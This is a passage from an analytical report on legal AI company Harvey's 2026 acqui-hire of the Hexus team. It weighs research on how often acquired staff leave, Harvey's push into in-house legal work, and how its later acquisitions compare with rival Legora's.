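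Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer and most acquired workers don't. To test this, Kim looked at how often each company's former employees had gone to startups. If they often had, the company probably attracted people who liked startups. Acquired workers were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave when their old company was more startup-like than the buyer by this measure. The same mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left.

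Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result with different data. They used more than 30 million résumés to match employees from two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies with similar people the buyers had hired directly. The acquired employees left at a much higher rate, and the gap was wider for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were highest in critical roles, including executive and technical ones, which is a risk for a buyer that wants a founder and engineers.

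In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart suggests that people who chose a startup may leave because they don't like working at a larger company, or because the sale gave them enough money to quit. Neither study shows how well retention pay works, because Kim couldn't see the employment contracts. The one hint in Kim's data is that the best-paid acquired workers showed no extra tendency to leave until the second year. Kim suggests they may have been waiting for their shares to reach the one-year cliff.

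These findings apply only loosely to Hexus. In Kim's study, the typical startup had 42 employees, and the typical buyer had 1,900 and was 23 years old. Harvey was about four years old and had 350 employees the summer before the deal, so Hexus's engineers were moving from one startup to a bigger one. They also probably had more choice than most of the workers Kim studied. Kim left founders out of the main analysis because they help decide on a sale, whereas a buyer would normally negotiate with each member of a team of four. Stuart says deals done only for talent are small and not very common, so most of the acquisitions in these studies probably had other purposes as well.

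Ordinary hires at a company like Harvey may also leave early. *Employee Tenure by Funding Stage* (2026), a study by the recruiting company Pin, found that 29.6% of people who join startups leave within 12 months. Pin and Kim measured departures differently, but Pin's figure is much closer to Kim's rate for acquired workers than to the 12% for ordinary hires. Hexus's engineers could leave as often as Kim's acquired workers did and still be fairly typical of startup employees.

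Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when workers had been at the startup for longer and when the buyer kept the startup separate. Pratap moved to Harvey with the team, which should help. But Harvey put the team into its existing business for in-house legal teams, and nobody could have worked at Hexus for very long. Kim's earlier study also found that buyers got better with each acquisition at keeping mismatched staff, and Harvey had made no acquisitions before Hexus.

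With only four people, retention depends heavily on chance. If each had a 34% chance of leaving in the first year, independently of the others, all four would stay about 19% of the time. If each had a 12% chance, that would rise to about 60%. Teammates often follow one another out, so the chance of keeping everyone is probably somewhat higher than these figures, and the chance of losing everyone is also higher than it would be if they left independently.

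## Why Harvey wanted the team

Harvey's executives said they wanted to speed up the company's work for in-house legal teams and to hire good engineers. *Harvey Expands via Targeted Acquisitions*, a note by the private-company research firm Sacra, suggests another reason, that people who built demo software could help Harvey's customers learn to use its product. Hiring seems to explain the deal best. Growing demand from in-house legal teams explains why Harvey needed more engineers and where it put them, but not why it picked these four.

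### The in-house market

A law firm usually charges its many clients for its lawyers' time, while an in-house legal team works for one company, which generally sees the team as a cost. *Harvey’s answer to growing in-house legal demand* (Taylor, 2026) describes in-house teams as facing more requests and tighter budgets at once. Much of their work also starts with colleagues who aren't lawyers.

Suppose a salesperson at a drug company needs a confidentiality agreement before talking to a hospital. The salesperson emails a company lawyer, who asks which hospital it is, what the talks are about and whether the hospital has sent its own form. The hospital has sent one, so the lawyer compares it with the company's playbook, changes two clauses and returns it. Meanwhile, the salesperson will probably have written again to ask for an update. The legal work might take twenty minutes, but the exchange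 can easily take a week.

Harvey sells software for most of these steps. *Legal at the Speed of Business*, its sales page for in-house teams, advertises a way to collect requests from across a company and send each one to a lawyer or an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks). Harvey's software can also check a contract against a playbook and suggest changes in the document. Law firms review contracts too, but they don't have a sales department regularly sending them forms. They worry more about keeping clients' documents apart, and much of what Harvey built early on for this matters less to an in-house team, which has only one client.

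Harvey also offers to show companies which work they could do themselves instead of paying outside lawyers. This is slightly awkward to sell, because those lawyers are Harvey's other main customers. In *How Harvey is Helping Law Firms and Companies Collaborate at Scale*, Weinberg and Pereyra (2026) assured law firms that Harvey's commitment to them wasn't changing, and argued that a firm and its client would work together more easily if both used Harvey.

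The founders said they started with law firms because a small startup needs focus and there are about 400,000 law firms worldwide. Later, the firms' clients began asking for the software too.

Harvey was also going to run out of large American law firms to sell to before it ran out of large American companies. Half of the Am Law 100, the 100 US law firms with the highest revenue, were customers by March 2026. By September, according to Ambrogi, 80% of them were customers, compared with 20% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. That left about 20 firms and 400 companies. Harvey can still sell to smaller law firms and to firms abroad, but few of them could place an order as large as Allen & Overy's.

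In-house teams accounted for 42% of Harvey's revenue and were growing faster than law firms, Weinberg said in June 2026, according to Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*. If ARR divides the same way, in-house teams were paying about $126 million a year, more than Harvey's total ARR the previous August. Harvey says the number of in-house teams using its product rose from over 500 in March to over 1,600 in October.

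### The advisory board

Harvey's in-house advisory board also suggests that the company meant what it said about this market. Harvey (2026) announced the board on March 16, less than two months after the Hexus deal. The six members are senior lawyers at the advertising group Dentsu, the database company MongoDB, the bank HSBC, the media company NBCUniversal, the conglomerate Koch and the hedge fund manager Bridgewater. Harvey asked them to advise on its direction, help it decide what to build first and talk frankly about how companies and law firms could work together.

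Harvey said it would set up boards for law firms and other customers later, so in-house lawyers got the first one, even though law firms were still the largest part of the customer base. Part of the reason may be that Harvey needed advice from in-house lawyers more. It had been developing its product with law firms for over three years and already knew what they wanted.

The board is also useful for marketing, since its members are customers with famous employers. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey announces heavyweight inaugural in-house advisory board* (2026) quotes Bridgewater's chief legal officer, Tracey Brady Yurko, as saying that Harvey had "turbo charged" her department's efforts to improve how it works. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor that co-led Harvey's March funding round, mentioned the board in a press release and listed HSBC and NBCUniversal among recent customer wins. But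 Harvey could have advertised its famous customers without setting up a board. Asking six general counsel (companies' top lawyers) what to build suggests that it planned to build a good deal for them.

### Enterprise experience

Weinberg told Artificial Lawyer that the Hexus team had "strong experience building for enterprise", which would help as Harvey expanded its in-house business, "especially in highly regulated areas". Enterprise software is made for large organisations, which ask for features that ordinary users rarely need. A bank may want employees to sign in through its own system, a log of everything they do, a block on connections from outside its network, and rules for when the software deletes data. Harvey advertises all of these. An engineer who has built such features before will probably build them faster and know which ones a bank's security department will insist on.

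Regulated industries were becoming important to Harvey. Weinberg told Sourcery that financial services was Harvey's fastest-growing industry, followed by pharmaceuticals. He said Harvey was adapting the product to each industry because a bank's legal and compliance needs differ greatly even from a private equity firm's. Two of the six advisory board members work for financial companies.

The Hexus team's qualifications for this work are mixed. Pratap had been an engineer at Oracle, which sells mainly to businesses, and at Walmart, one of the world's largest organisations. But Google and Twitter are best known for consumer products, and the customers who reviewed Hexus were mostly marketers, support staff and startup founders. The team would have learned something about protecting customers' secrets from building Hexus's tool for hiding private data, but building software for a bank's lawyers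 is quite different work.

Burke praised the team for almost the opposite quality. She told Legal IT Insider that the engineers focused on "the daily tools that we use in our personal lives", and that Harvey wanted more of that in its enterprise technology. In-house software arguably needs both skills, because the drug company's security department has to approve it and then the salesperson has to be willing to use it instead of emailing a lawyer.

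Neither skill solves the problem of price. In Sacra's *Healthcare company associate GC on where legal AI products break down*, an in-house lawyer who had compared Harvey with other products called price "for sure the biggest hurdle". The lawyer's company paid $30 per user per month for ChatGPT and could do almost everything it needed with the tools it had. The lawyer most wanted contract management software that could learn from the team's own documents. This is one person's view, but it suggests that Harvey had to build products that a general chatbot couldn't easily replace, which required engineers.

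### Intake

In October 2026 Harvey announced Intake, a product aimed at the salesperson's problem. According to LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026), Intake picks up a request in the tools employees already use, gathers the missing details, runs an agent that the legal team has approved, and brings in a lawyer when the result needs review. Contract requests go to Harvey's Contract Intelligence product, where the salesperson can follow their progress without a paid Harvey account. Harvey planned to open early access that month.

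Legora, a Swedish rival, announced its own Intake tool for in-house teams at about the same time. LawFuel reports that the launches were a day apart, while Law360's *Harvey And Legora Debut Rival 'Intake' Tools On Same Day* dates both to a Wednesday. Legora's version works in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and writes a first draft for a lawyer to check.

The Hexus engineers could plausibly have worked on Harvey's Intake, which is for in-house teams and has to be easy for people without legal training to use. But Harvey doesn't seem to have publicly credited them with any product, including Intake, and Pratap's current role isn't public either. In January, Burke said only that the team would start with in-house work and eventually move to other parts of the business. Companies rarely name the engineers behind a feature, so the lack of credit is weak evidence of how much the team has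 done.

### Hiring

Burke told Legal IT Insider that Harvey was looking at "product tuck-ins" and "talent tuck-ins" to get through its product roadmap faster. A tuck-in is a small acquisition that the buyer absorbs into its existing business, either for a product the target has already built or for its people, who will then build something else. Hexus was clearly a talent tuck-in, since Olto ended up with the software.

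Speaking of acquisitions in general, Weinberg told Sourcery that talent was "the number one thing" a buyer should look for, because strong teams can now rebuild existing software from scratch faster than ever. By that reasoning, even a good demo tool would have been worth little to Harvey. Artificial Lawyer had guessed in January that any further deals might also be meant to bring in people to build features rather than to acquire existing ones.

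Harvey was hiring so quickly that four more people hardly mattered. It grew from 350 employees in August 2025 to about 960 in June 2026, or roughly 60 more each month. Four people is about two days of that growth. Over 200 of the 960 were lawyers and others worked in sales, so the four engineers were a larger share of the engineering team than of the whole company, but negotiating an acquisition still seems like a lot of trouble to hire them.

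Burke said Harvey wanted the team because they were senior people who enjoyed working on the in-house problem, a combination she called "unique". That is probably a bit generous, as Hexus hadn't made legal software. The four were also used to working together, so Harvey could give them a project straight away, whereas four separate recruits would have to learn to work together first. Pratap had also run a whole product, from talking to customers to deciding what to build next, and people who have done that can be hard to recruit because many would rather start another company.

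Harvey's chief technology officer, Siva Gurumurthy, may have found the team easier to judge than most. Harvey's *5 Questions With Siva Gurumurthy* (2025) mentions that he was once a director of engineering at Twitter, where Baweja also worked. Neither has said publicly that they knew each other there, so the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

Harvey may also have wanted practice at buying companies. A first acquisition teaches a company how to vet a target, set pay and settle new people in, and mistakes do less damage with four people than with forty. No executive gave this as a reason, but Weinberg called the deal "an early indicator" that Harvey was open to more acquisitions, and the company has since made others.

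### The Bengaluru office

Burke's mention of India fits the plan for two of the four engineers to join Harvey there. Harvey (2025) had announced on July 10, 2025, that it would open an office in Bengaluru later that year for engineering, sales and operations. Bar & Bench's *Harvey AI to open new Bengaluru office* named three large law firms in India that already used Harvey.

Weinberg told Gopalakrishnan in an interview for the India Business Law Journal that Harvey would start its office in India with engineers, product staff and designers. Gurumurthy, who had built teams in India before, was to lead them. He said they would work on important projects for customers everywhere, not only in India.

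According to Legal IT Insider, the office did open in 2025. This fits with Simplify's *Software Engineer* (2025), a job advert posted on December 23 for a backend engineer to work in person in Bengaluru. The office was therefore open, or at least recruiting, before anyone from Hexus could have joined it.

Two experienced engineers could still have been valuable to such a new office. They were probably already in India and working remotely with colleagues in San Francisco, as Harvey needed its Bengaluru staff to do. The office also still had gaps to fill. Legal Tech Roles' undated advert *Group Product Manager, Knowledge Platform* was for Harvey's first product manager in India, who would work with an engineering team already there. Hiring in India is a good explanation for why Harvey wanted half of the team, though it could have hired two engineers in Bengaluru without buying Hexus.

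### Whether Harvey wanted the demo skills

Hexus specialised in showing people how to use software, and software for lawyers is worth little if they don't use it. Sacra argues that this expertise fits Harvey's in-house business, where a supplier often wins by getting a customer's non-legal staff started and showing them clearly how each task works. The argument is reasonable, because a company might buy Harvey for 50 lawyers and then need 5,000 employees to send their requests through it, which is too many people to train in sessions.

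Harvey's announcement doesn't mention this reason, however. In it, Harvey praised Pratap and Baweja for their understanding of enterprise products, technical skill and attention to customers, and mentioned demos only when describing what Hexus was. Artificial Lawyer called the demo work "useful" but expected Harvey to put the engineers on other things.

Sacra also describes integrating Hexus's tools into Harvey, but the tools went to Olto. Harvey may have kept a licence to use the software, though neither company has mentioned one. Harvey probably didn't want the tools badly, since it let another company take them. The engineers could build something similar, subject to any limits in the two deals.

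Harvey also had other ways to teach its customers. By February 2026 it was advertising Harvey Academy, which offers on-demand training and step-by-step guidance, on its website. The Hexus engineers had barely arrived, so they are unlikely to have built it. Harvey also sends "legal engineers", many of them former lawyers, to adapt the software to each customer and help its staff change how they work. Sourcery describes them as essential to getting customers to use the product.

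A weaker version of the idea is more convincing. People who spent over two years turning complicated software into five clear steps probably learned what confuses users, which would help them design a simple screen for the drug company's salesperson. Burke's remark about tools from our personal lives fits this view. But this is a reason to like the engineers, so it adds little to the hiring explanation.

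### Growth since the deal

Harvey has grown a great deal since January. The table combines its valuation at each date with the nearest available figures for its size.

| | Valuation | ARR | Customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $5 billion | over $100 million | over 500 | 350 |
| January 2026 | $8 billion | $190 million | over 1,000 | over 500 |
| March 2026 | $11 billion | – | 1,300 | – |
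| June 2026 | $11 billion | about $300 million | nearly 2,000 | about 960 |
| September 2026 | $15.5 billion | over $400 million | over 3,000 | – |

The January staff figure is from Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026) and refers to the end of 2025. The March figures are from GIC, and the June ones are from Weinberg's interview. The September valuation is from Harvey's announcement (2026), though some outlets gave the $15.6 billion that Stanciuc reported.

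The growth in the table started before the Hexus deal, so it doesn't show that the deal was a success. ARR went from over $100 million to $190 million in the five months before the deal, or about 14% a month. In the eight months after it, ARR grew by about 10% a month, though Harvey added more dollars each month than before. The slower percentage growth isn't evidence against the Hexus team either, because fast-growing companies usually see their growth rate fall as they get bigger.

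The timing also makes a large effect unlikely. Investors set the $11 billion valuation about two months after the announcement, and the two engineers in India weren't due to start until February. Large companies and banks often take months to choose software and sign a contract, so most of the customers who joined by March must have started talking to Harvey before the Hexus team did any work there.

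Weinberg explained the growth differently, telling Sourcery that it was "100% product" and crediting a switch to cloud agents, which run on remote servers and can work through long tasks. Harvey's monthly use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose from one trillion in January to an expected 12 or 13 trillion in June. That increase overstates how much more customers were doing, since an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. But the share of monthly users who were active on a typical day also rose, from about 36% to just over half. The Hexus engineers may have helped with the switch, though Weinberg didn't mention them.

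Harvey had other help selling to in-house teams. In April 2026 Axiom, a company that supplies businesses with lawyers, began offering Harvey to its own customers, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Axiom rolls out Harvey for in-house legal teams* (2026). LawFuel reports that Legora, a competitor, said in October that in-house use of its software was growing more than three times as fast as use by law firms, and that company legal departments made up about half of its UK clients. Legora achieved this growth without the Hexus team, so much of Harvey's in-house growth would probably have happened without the team too.

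Four people were also less than half a percent of Harvey's staff by June. A few engineers can still have an outsized effect if they build the right thing, and Harvey may know that these four did. Outsiders can't separate their work from that of several hundred colleagues.

Harvey's growth has at least made it more likely that acquired staff with Harvey shares could one day sell them easily. Lewallen (2026) reports in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing* that Harvey has discussed a possible stock market listing with Latham & Watkins, the law firm that handled the Hexus deal. The talks were preliminary, and as of November Harvey had no immediate plans to list.

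## How Harvey's later acquisitions compare

Harvey bought three more companies in 2026: Lume in March, Benchmark in July and Guardrails AI in September. Lume was an acqui-hire, like Hexus. Benchmark had a product and customers that Harvey wanted to keep. The Guardrails AI deal falls between those two. Harvey's rival Legora announced five acquisitions in the same year and was generally more interested in the software.

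| Company | What it made | Who joined Harvey | What happened to the product | What Harvey said it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexus (January) | Product demos and guides | Four people, according to the plan | Olto bought it | Faster work for in-house legal teams |
| Lume (March) | Software for moving customers' data between systems | Two co-founders | Lume was to close | Talent, to help set up customers |
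| Benchmark (July) | A searchable store of an investment firm's past work | The co-founders and their team | Harvey plans to build it into its own product | A bigger asset management business |
| Guardrails AI (September) | Tools for testing and limiting AI agents | The co-founders and their team | Harvey hasn't said | More reliable agents |

Harvey gave no price in any of the four announcements.

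### Lume

Lume used AI to move new business customers' data into a vendor's software, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires data integration startup Lume* (2026). This work includes matching up columns and converting their contents. For example, one customer's database might have a column called "CUST_NO" where the software expects "client number", and another might write its dates in a different order.

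Harvey has to connect its own software to customers' systems too. It wanted Lume's founders to support its "forward deployed" work, in which staff help customers directly (Harvey, 2026). Gurumurthy, the chief technology officer, called the Lume deal Harvey's "second acquisition this year focused on talent". The first was Hexus, so this is Harvey's clearest statement that it bought Hexus for its people.

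Lume was more purely an acquihire than Hexus. Legal IT Insider reported that it had five employees and that one of its three co-founders wasn't joining Harvey. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Does 2nd Acquihire, This Time With Lume* reported Harvey's statement that it was hiring only the other two and that Lume would cease to operate. Lume's customers apparently had to find another tool, whereas Hexus's software got a new owner.

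Lume had raised $4.2 million, in November 2025 according to Legal IT Insider, four months before the deal. If that date is right, a team of five is very unlikely to have spent it all, so Lume's investors may have recovered some of their money from the company's remaining cash, whatever Harvey paid.

According to Artificial Lawyer, both acquired startups had capable founders and well-known investors, but their products perhaps hadn't grown much, which made the founders easier to hire.

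Harvey had made a similar deal two years earlier, in April 2024, when the founders of Mirage, a startup that designed custom language models, agreed to join its applied research group. One of Mirage's projects turned written descriptions into 3D objects, which has little to do with law. Wilson Sonsini, which represented Mirage, calls the deal an acquisition. Hexus was Harvey's first acquisition only if the Mirage deal counts as a hiring agreement, and the Mirage and Hexus deals may not have been very different.

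### Benchmark

Private investment firms build up a lot of knowledge that their own staff can't easily find. A firm thinking of buying a chain of dental clinics, for example, may have turned down a similar chain four years ago because the dentists kept leaving, but the reasons are in an old memo and a few emails. Benchmark's software puts memos, financial models, emails and legal documents into one searchable system. Investors use it to screen deals, draft investment memos and monitor the companies they own (Saunders, 2026, *Harvey strengthens asset management offering with Benchmark acquisition*).

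Harvey clearly wanted Benchmark's product. Weinberg said that when Harvey asked its asset management customers which tools they trusted, Benchmark came up in nearly every conversation. Nobody at Harvey had said anything similar about Hexus's demos. Harvey (2026) also promised to prioritize continuity of service for Benchmark's customers and said it would integrate the software's capabilities into its own product.

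Harvey said Benchmark's customers managed more than $2 trillion. That figure doesn't measure Benchmark's own size, and a few very large firms could make up most of it. Harvey didn't say how many customers Benchmark had or what they paid. Harvey already had 50 asset management customers, some of whom also used Benchmark.

Accounts differ on whether buying Benchmark took Harvey beyond legal work. Saunders thinks it did. Weinberg denied it in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Buys Benchmark Asset Management Startup* (2026) and said the aim was to help with the legal work that asset managers generate. Saunders is more convincing, because Harvey's own announcement described covering a deal "from first screen to investment committee". Deciding whether to buy a company is an investor's job, even if lawyers later draft the contract. Harvey had also moved in this direction before the acquisition. The investment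 firm Blue Owl had been using Harvey across the company, including in its investment teams, since September 2025.

### Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI made tools that developers use to test and limit the behavior of AI agents. Harvey announced the acquisition alongside its September funding round, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Raises $550m at $15.5bn Val, Buys Guardrails AI* (2026).

Harvey's agents now work on a task for hours or days, which makes mistakes more serious. A lawyer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot about one contract can notice and ask again. An agent that reviews 3,000 contracts over a weekend might misinterpret its instructions in the first hour and repeat the error until Monday. Weinberg said every law firm asks how Harvey knows what an agent will do before letting it do client work.

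Harvey (2026) mostly praised the Guardrails AI team's expertise, which it said would strengthen Harvey's in-house safeguards and tests. It said the team would start on Harvey's AI work immediately. Harvey didn't say what would happen to Guardrails AI's products or customers, although it had reassured Benchmark's customers two months earlier. Some of Guardrails AI's tools are open source, so their users can use and change the code themselves and depend less on Harvey's plans.

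The Guardrails AI engineers' experience fit their new jobs much more closely than the Hexus engineers' did. They had spent three years making agents more predictable, which is what Harvey hired them to do. The Hexus engineers had made demo software before Harvey hired them to work on legal software.

Apparently, Guardrails AI's open-source code had also caught on with developers, while Hexus's product hadn't caught on with its users. Harvey said the code was getting more than 250,000 downloads a month. Downloads are a poor count of users, because automated systems often download the same code repeatedly. Free code also doesn't necessarily bring in revenue.

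### Whether Harvey buys for talent

Artificial Lawyer guessed in January that Harvey would buy companies for their people, not their features. That was right about Lume and mostly right about Guardrails AI, but wrong or at least incomplete about Benchmark, because Harvey wanted its product as well as its team.

If the guess meant only that Harvey would want the staff, it would be hard to get wrong, since some staff joined in every deal. A better test is whether Harvey would have wanted the company without its product. Harvey plainly wanted Lume on those terms. Guardrails AI's engineers could probably rebuild what Harvey needed inside Harvey's own software. Without its product, Benchmark would have been a small group of engineers who knew a lot about investment firms. That knowledge is useful, but Harvey's customers had been recommending the product.

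The later deals were probably more complicated too. Latham & Watkins (2026) listed eight lawyers for Benchmark, and its notice on Guardrails AI listed nine, compared with five for Hexus and Lume together. The additions included specialists in tax and executive pay, whom a buyer is more likely to need when it takes on a whole team. Latham named two intellectual property lawyers for Benchmark and none for Guardrails AI, which fits with Harvey caring more about owning Benchmark's software than Guardrails AI's. These notices may not list everyone who worked on a deal.

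Burke had mentioned both product and talent tuck-ins in January, so the Benchmark deal doesn't necessarily mean that Harvey changed its mind. Harvey made the talent deals first. With only four deals in the year, it's too early to say that the company now prefers product deals.

### Legora's acquisitions

Legora announced its first acquisition a day after it raised $550 million in March. Four more followed within 20 weeks.

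| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it made | Staff | Legora's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter AI | March 11 | Agents that draft and edit documents and reply to clients | 9 or 10 | Rebuild the technology in Legora |
| Qura | April 23 | Legal research databases, mostly for the EU | About 10 | Expand to larger markets, including the US |
| Graceview | May 6 | Alerts about new regulation | Fewer than 20 | Add the alerts to Legora |
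| Cadastral | June 2 | Agents for commercial property work | 10 | Enter the property industry and open a New York engineering office |
| Wexler | July 29 | Software that finds facts in case documents | 18 | Add the software to Legora and open a London engineering office |

The five products do different parts of a lawyer's work. Suppose a law firm represents the owner of an office building in a dispute with a tenant. When the tenant's lawyer sends an email, Walter's agent finds the earlier documents in the firm's files and drafts a reply. Qura finds the relevant cases. Wexler goes through thousands of old emails and lists who promised what and when, with a source for each fact. Cadastral helps review the owner's other leases, and Graceview warns the firm if a new rule affects them. Legora wants lawyers to be able to do all this without leaving its software.

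Legora's purchase of Qura is the best example of buying a product. A language model can't reliably answer a legal question unless it can look up the law, and Legora argues that only a small fraction of legal data is publicly indexed and open to general AI models. Qura had organised legal sources into databases that AI could search, and its competition law product covered 27 jurisdictions. Good engineers could build another search tool fairly quickly, but collecting and organising the material takes longer. Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Buys Swedish Legal Research Startup Qura* (2026) called the deal "a real acquisition", in contrast to Legora's moves that looked more like acqui-hires.

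Even so, Qura didn't give Legora a collection to match those of the big legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Qura had raised only €2.1 million in 2024, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legora acquires Qura to add legal research to its tech stack*. Clio, a Canadian legal software company, paid $1 billion for the research company vLex in 2025. Legora has had to keep spending on research since it bought Qura. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora announced in September that it was hiring lawyers as editors to help its software cite cases accurately.

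Graceview, which Legora acquired, is a similar case. It monitors tens of thousands of official sources in more than 100 jurisdictions, which would be tedious to set up again. Capital Brief's *Legora snaps up Melbourne regtech Graceview* puts its earlier funding at just 1.5 million Australian dollars (about US$1 million). White & Case, Legora's law firm on the deal, confirms that Legora will integrate the monitoring into its platform.

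Walter was closer to an acqui-hire. Its whole team was joining Legora to rebuild the technology there, and eight of its nine employees were moving from Canada to Stockholm, according to BetaKit's *Walter acquired by Legora as legaltech sector consolidation continues*. The ninth was to run Legora's Canadian business. (Tech.eu's *Legora makes first acquisition, as it expands North America presence* (2026) puts the number of employees at ten.) Legora also highlighted Walter's relationships with two large Canadian law firms, so the deal gave Legora some help with sales too.

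Legora also wanted people from its later deals. Legora (2026) planned to build its New York engineering office around Cadastral's team and to have more than 200 people in the city by the end of the year. Goodwin (2026), which represented Wexler and is one of its customers, says Legora's London office will likewise be built around Wexler's engineers. But Legora usually bought a team together with its product, while Harvey twice took only the team.

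### Teams or products

Hiring only the team lets a buyer build a feature its own way. The buyer's customers still sign in to one place, and their security departments have one product to check. The buyer also doesn't have to support the startup's old customers, who may want quite different things. If Harvey had kept Hexus's software running, it would have had to answer marketers' questions about their demos.

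Weinberg's view that strong teams can now rebuild existing software quickly also supports this approach. But if that is right, a rival can rebuild the same feature too, so neither buying nor building it gives a company much of a lead. Products that depend on data, such as Qura's, should hold their value better.

The disadvantage is that the buyer still has to build something. Harvey got no new feature from Hexus or Lume when it announced the acquisitions. If the engineers leave early, as acquired staff often do, Harvey may gain little for its money. A buyer that also owns the product faces only somewhat less risk. If Qura's founders left, Legora would still have Qura's databases, but someone would have to add new court decisions and fix the search when it broke.

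Buying a product is faster than building one and gives salespeople more to sell. It can also bring in a new type of customer. Cadastral, for example, had more than 50 customers in commercial property, including the property services company JLL. Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Buys Cadastral Agentic Real Estate Platform* (2026) describes acquisitions as a sensible way to compete with Harvey, since a wider range of products should bring in more revenue and each deal adds good staff.

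The startups probably brought little revenue of their own. Legora said that Qura's revenue was growing by 40% a month and that Cadastral's had averaged the same rate. Revenue growing that fast increases about 57-fold in a year, but Legora gave no starting figure for either company, so the amounts could still be small. It also said that Wexler's revenue had grown eightfold in a year, again without giving the amount. Each company had at most 20 people, so most of the benefit would have to come from selling their software to Legora's much larger customer base.

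That requires the products to work together, which takes time and money. Walter's team had to rebuild its technology even though Legora had just bought it. Customers may also worry about what the new owner will do. ComplexDiscovery's *Legora to acquire Wexler* (2026) advised Wexler's law firm customers to ask for commitments about their contracts and the product's future while the deal was new. It noted that nobody had yet independently confirmed the deal had closed.

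An acquisition can also strain a partnership. In May, Legora announced a partnership with Everlaw, whose software helps lawyers sort evidence, to let lawyers bring facts from Everlaw into their Legora drafts. Two months later, Legora was buying Wexler, which does some of the same work as Everlaw, so Everlaw now has less reason to send its customers to Legora. Harvey's deal for Lume's founders created no such obvious conflict.

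Artificial Lawyer warned that too many acquisitions can disturb a company's culture and cause "operational indigestion". For Legora, combining five separately built products in a few months is harder than absorbing the staff. The five startups had fewer than 70 employees between them, far fewer than Legora planned to have in North America alone. Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Buys Graceview For Compliance Needs* (2026) had already remarked in May that Legora seemed to be building in all directions at once.

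Growth figures don't show which approach works better. Legora's ARR passed $100 million by April and $200 million by October, when investors valued it at $8.8 billion, according to *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is at most 44 times ARR, compared with at most 39 times for Harvey in September. The small difference could easily come from Legora growing from a lower base. Both companies were also hiring and building their own products, which probably mattered much more than buying a handful of tiny startups.

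As of early December 2026, Harvey does not seem to have announced another acquisition since Guardrails AI, nor Legora since Wexler. Harvey announced $550 million in new funding alongside the Guardrails AI deal, and Legora raised the same amount after announcing the Wexler deal, so both can afford more acquisitions. Artificial Lawyer heard in June that Legora had looked at buying a large North American software company in a field close to law, with far more than ten employees, but Legora does not seem to have bought such a company.
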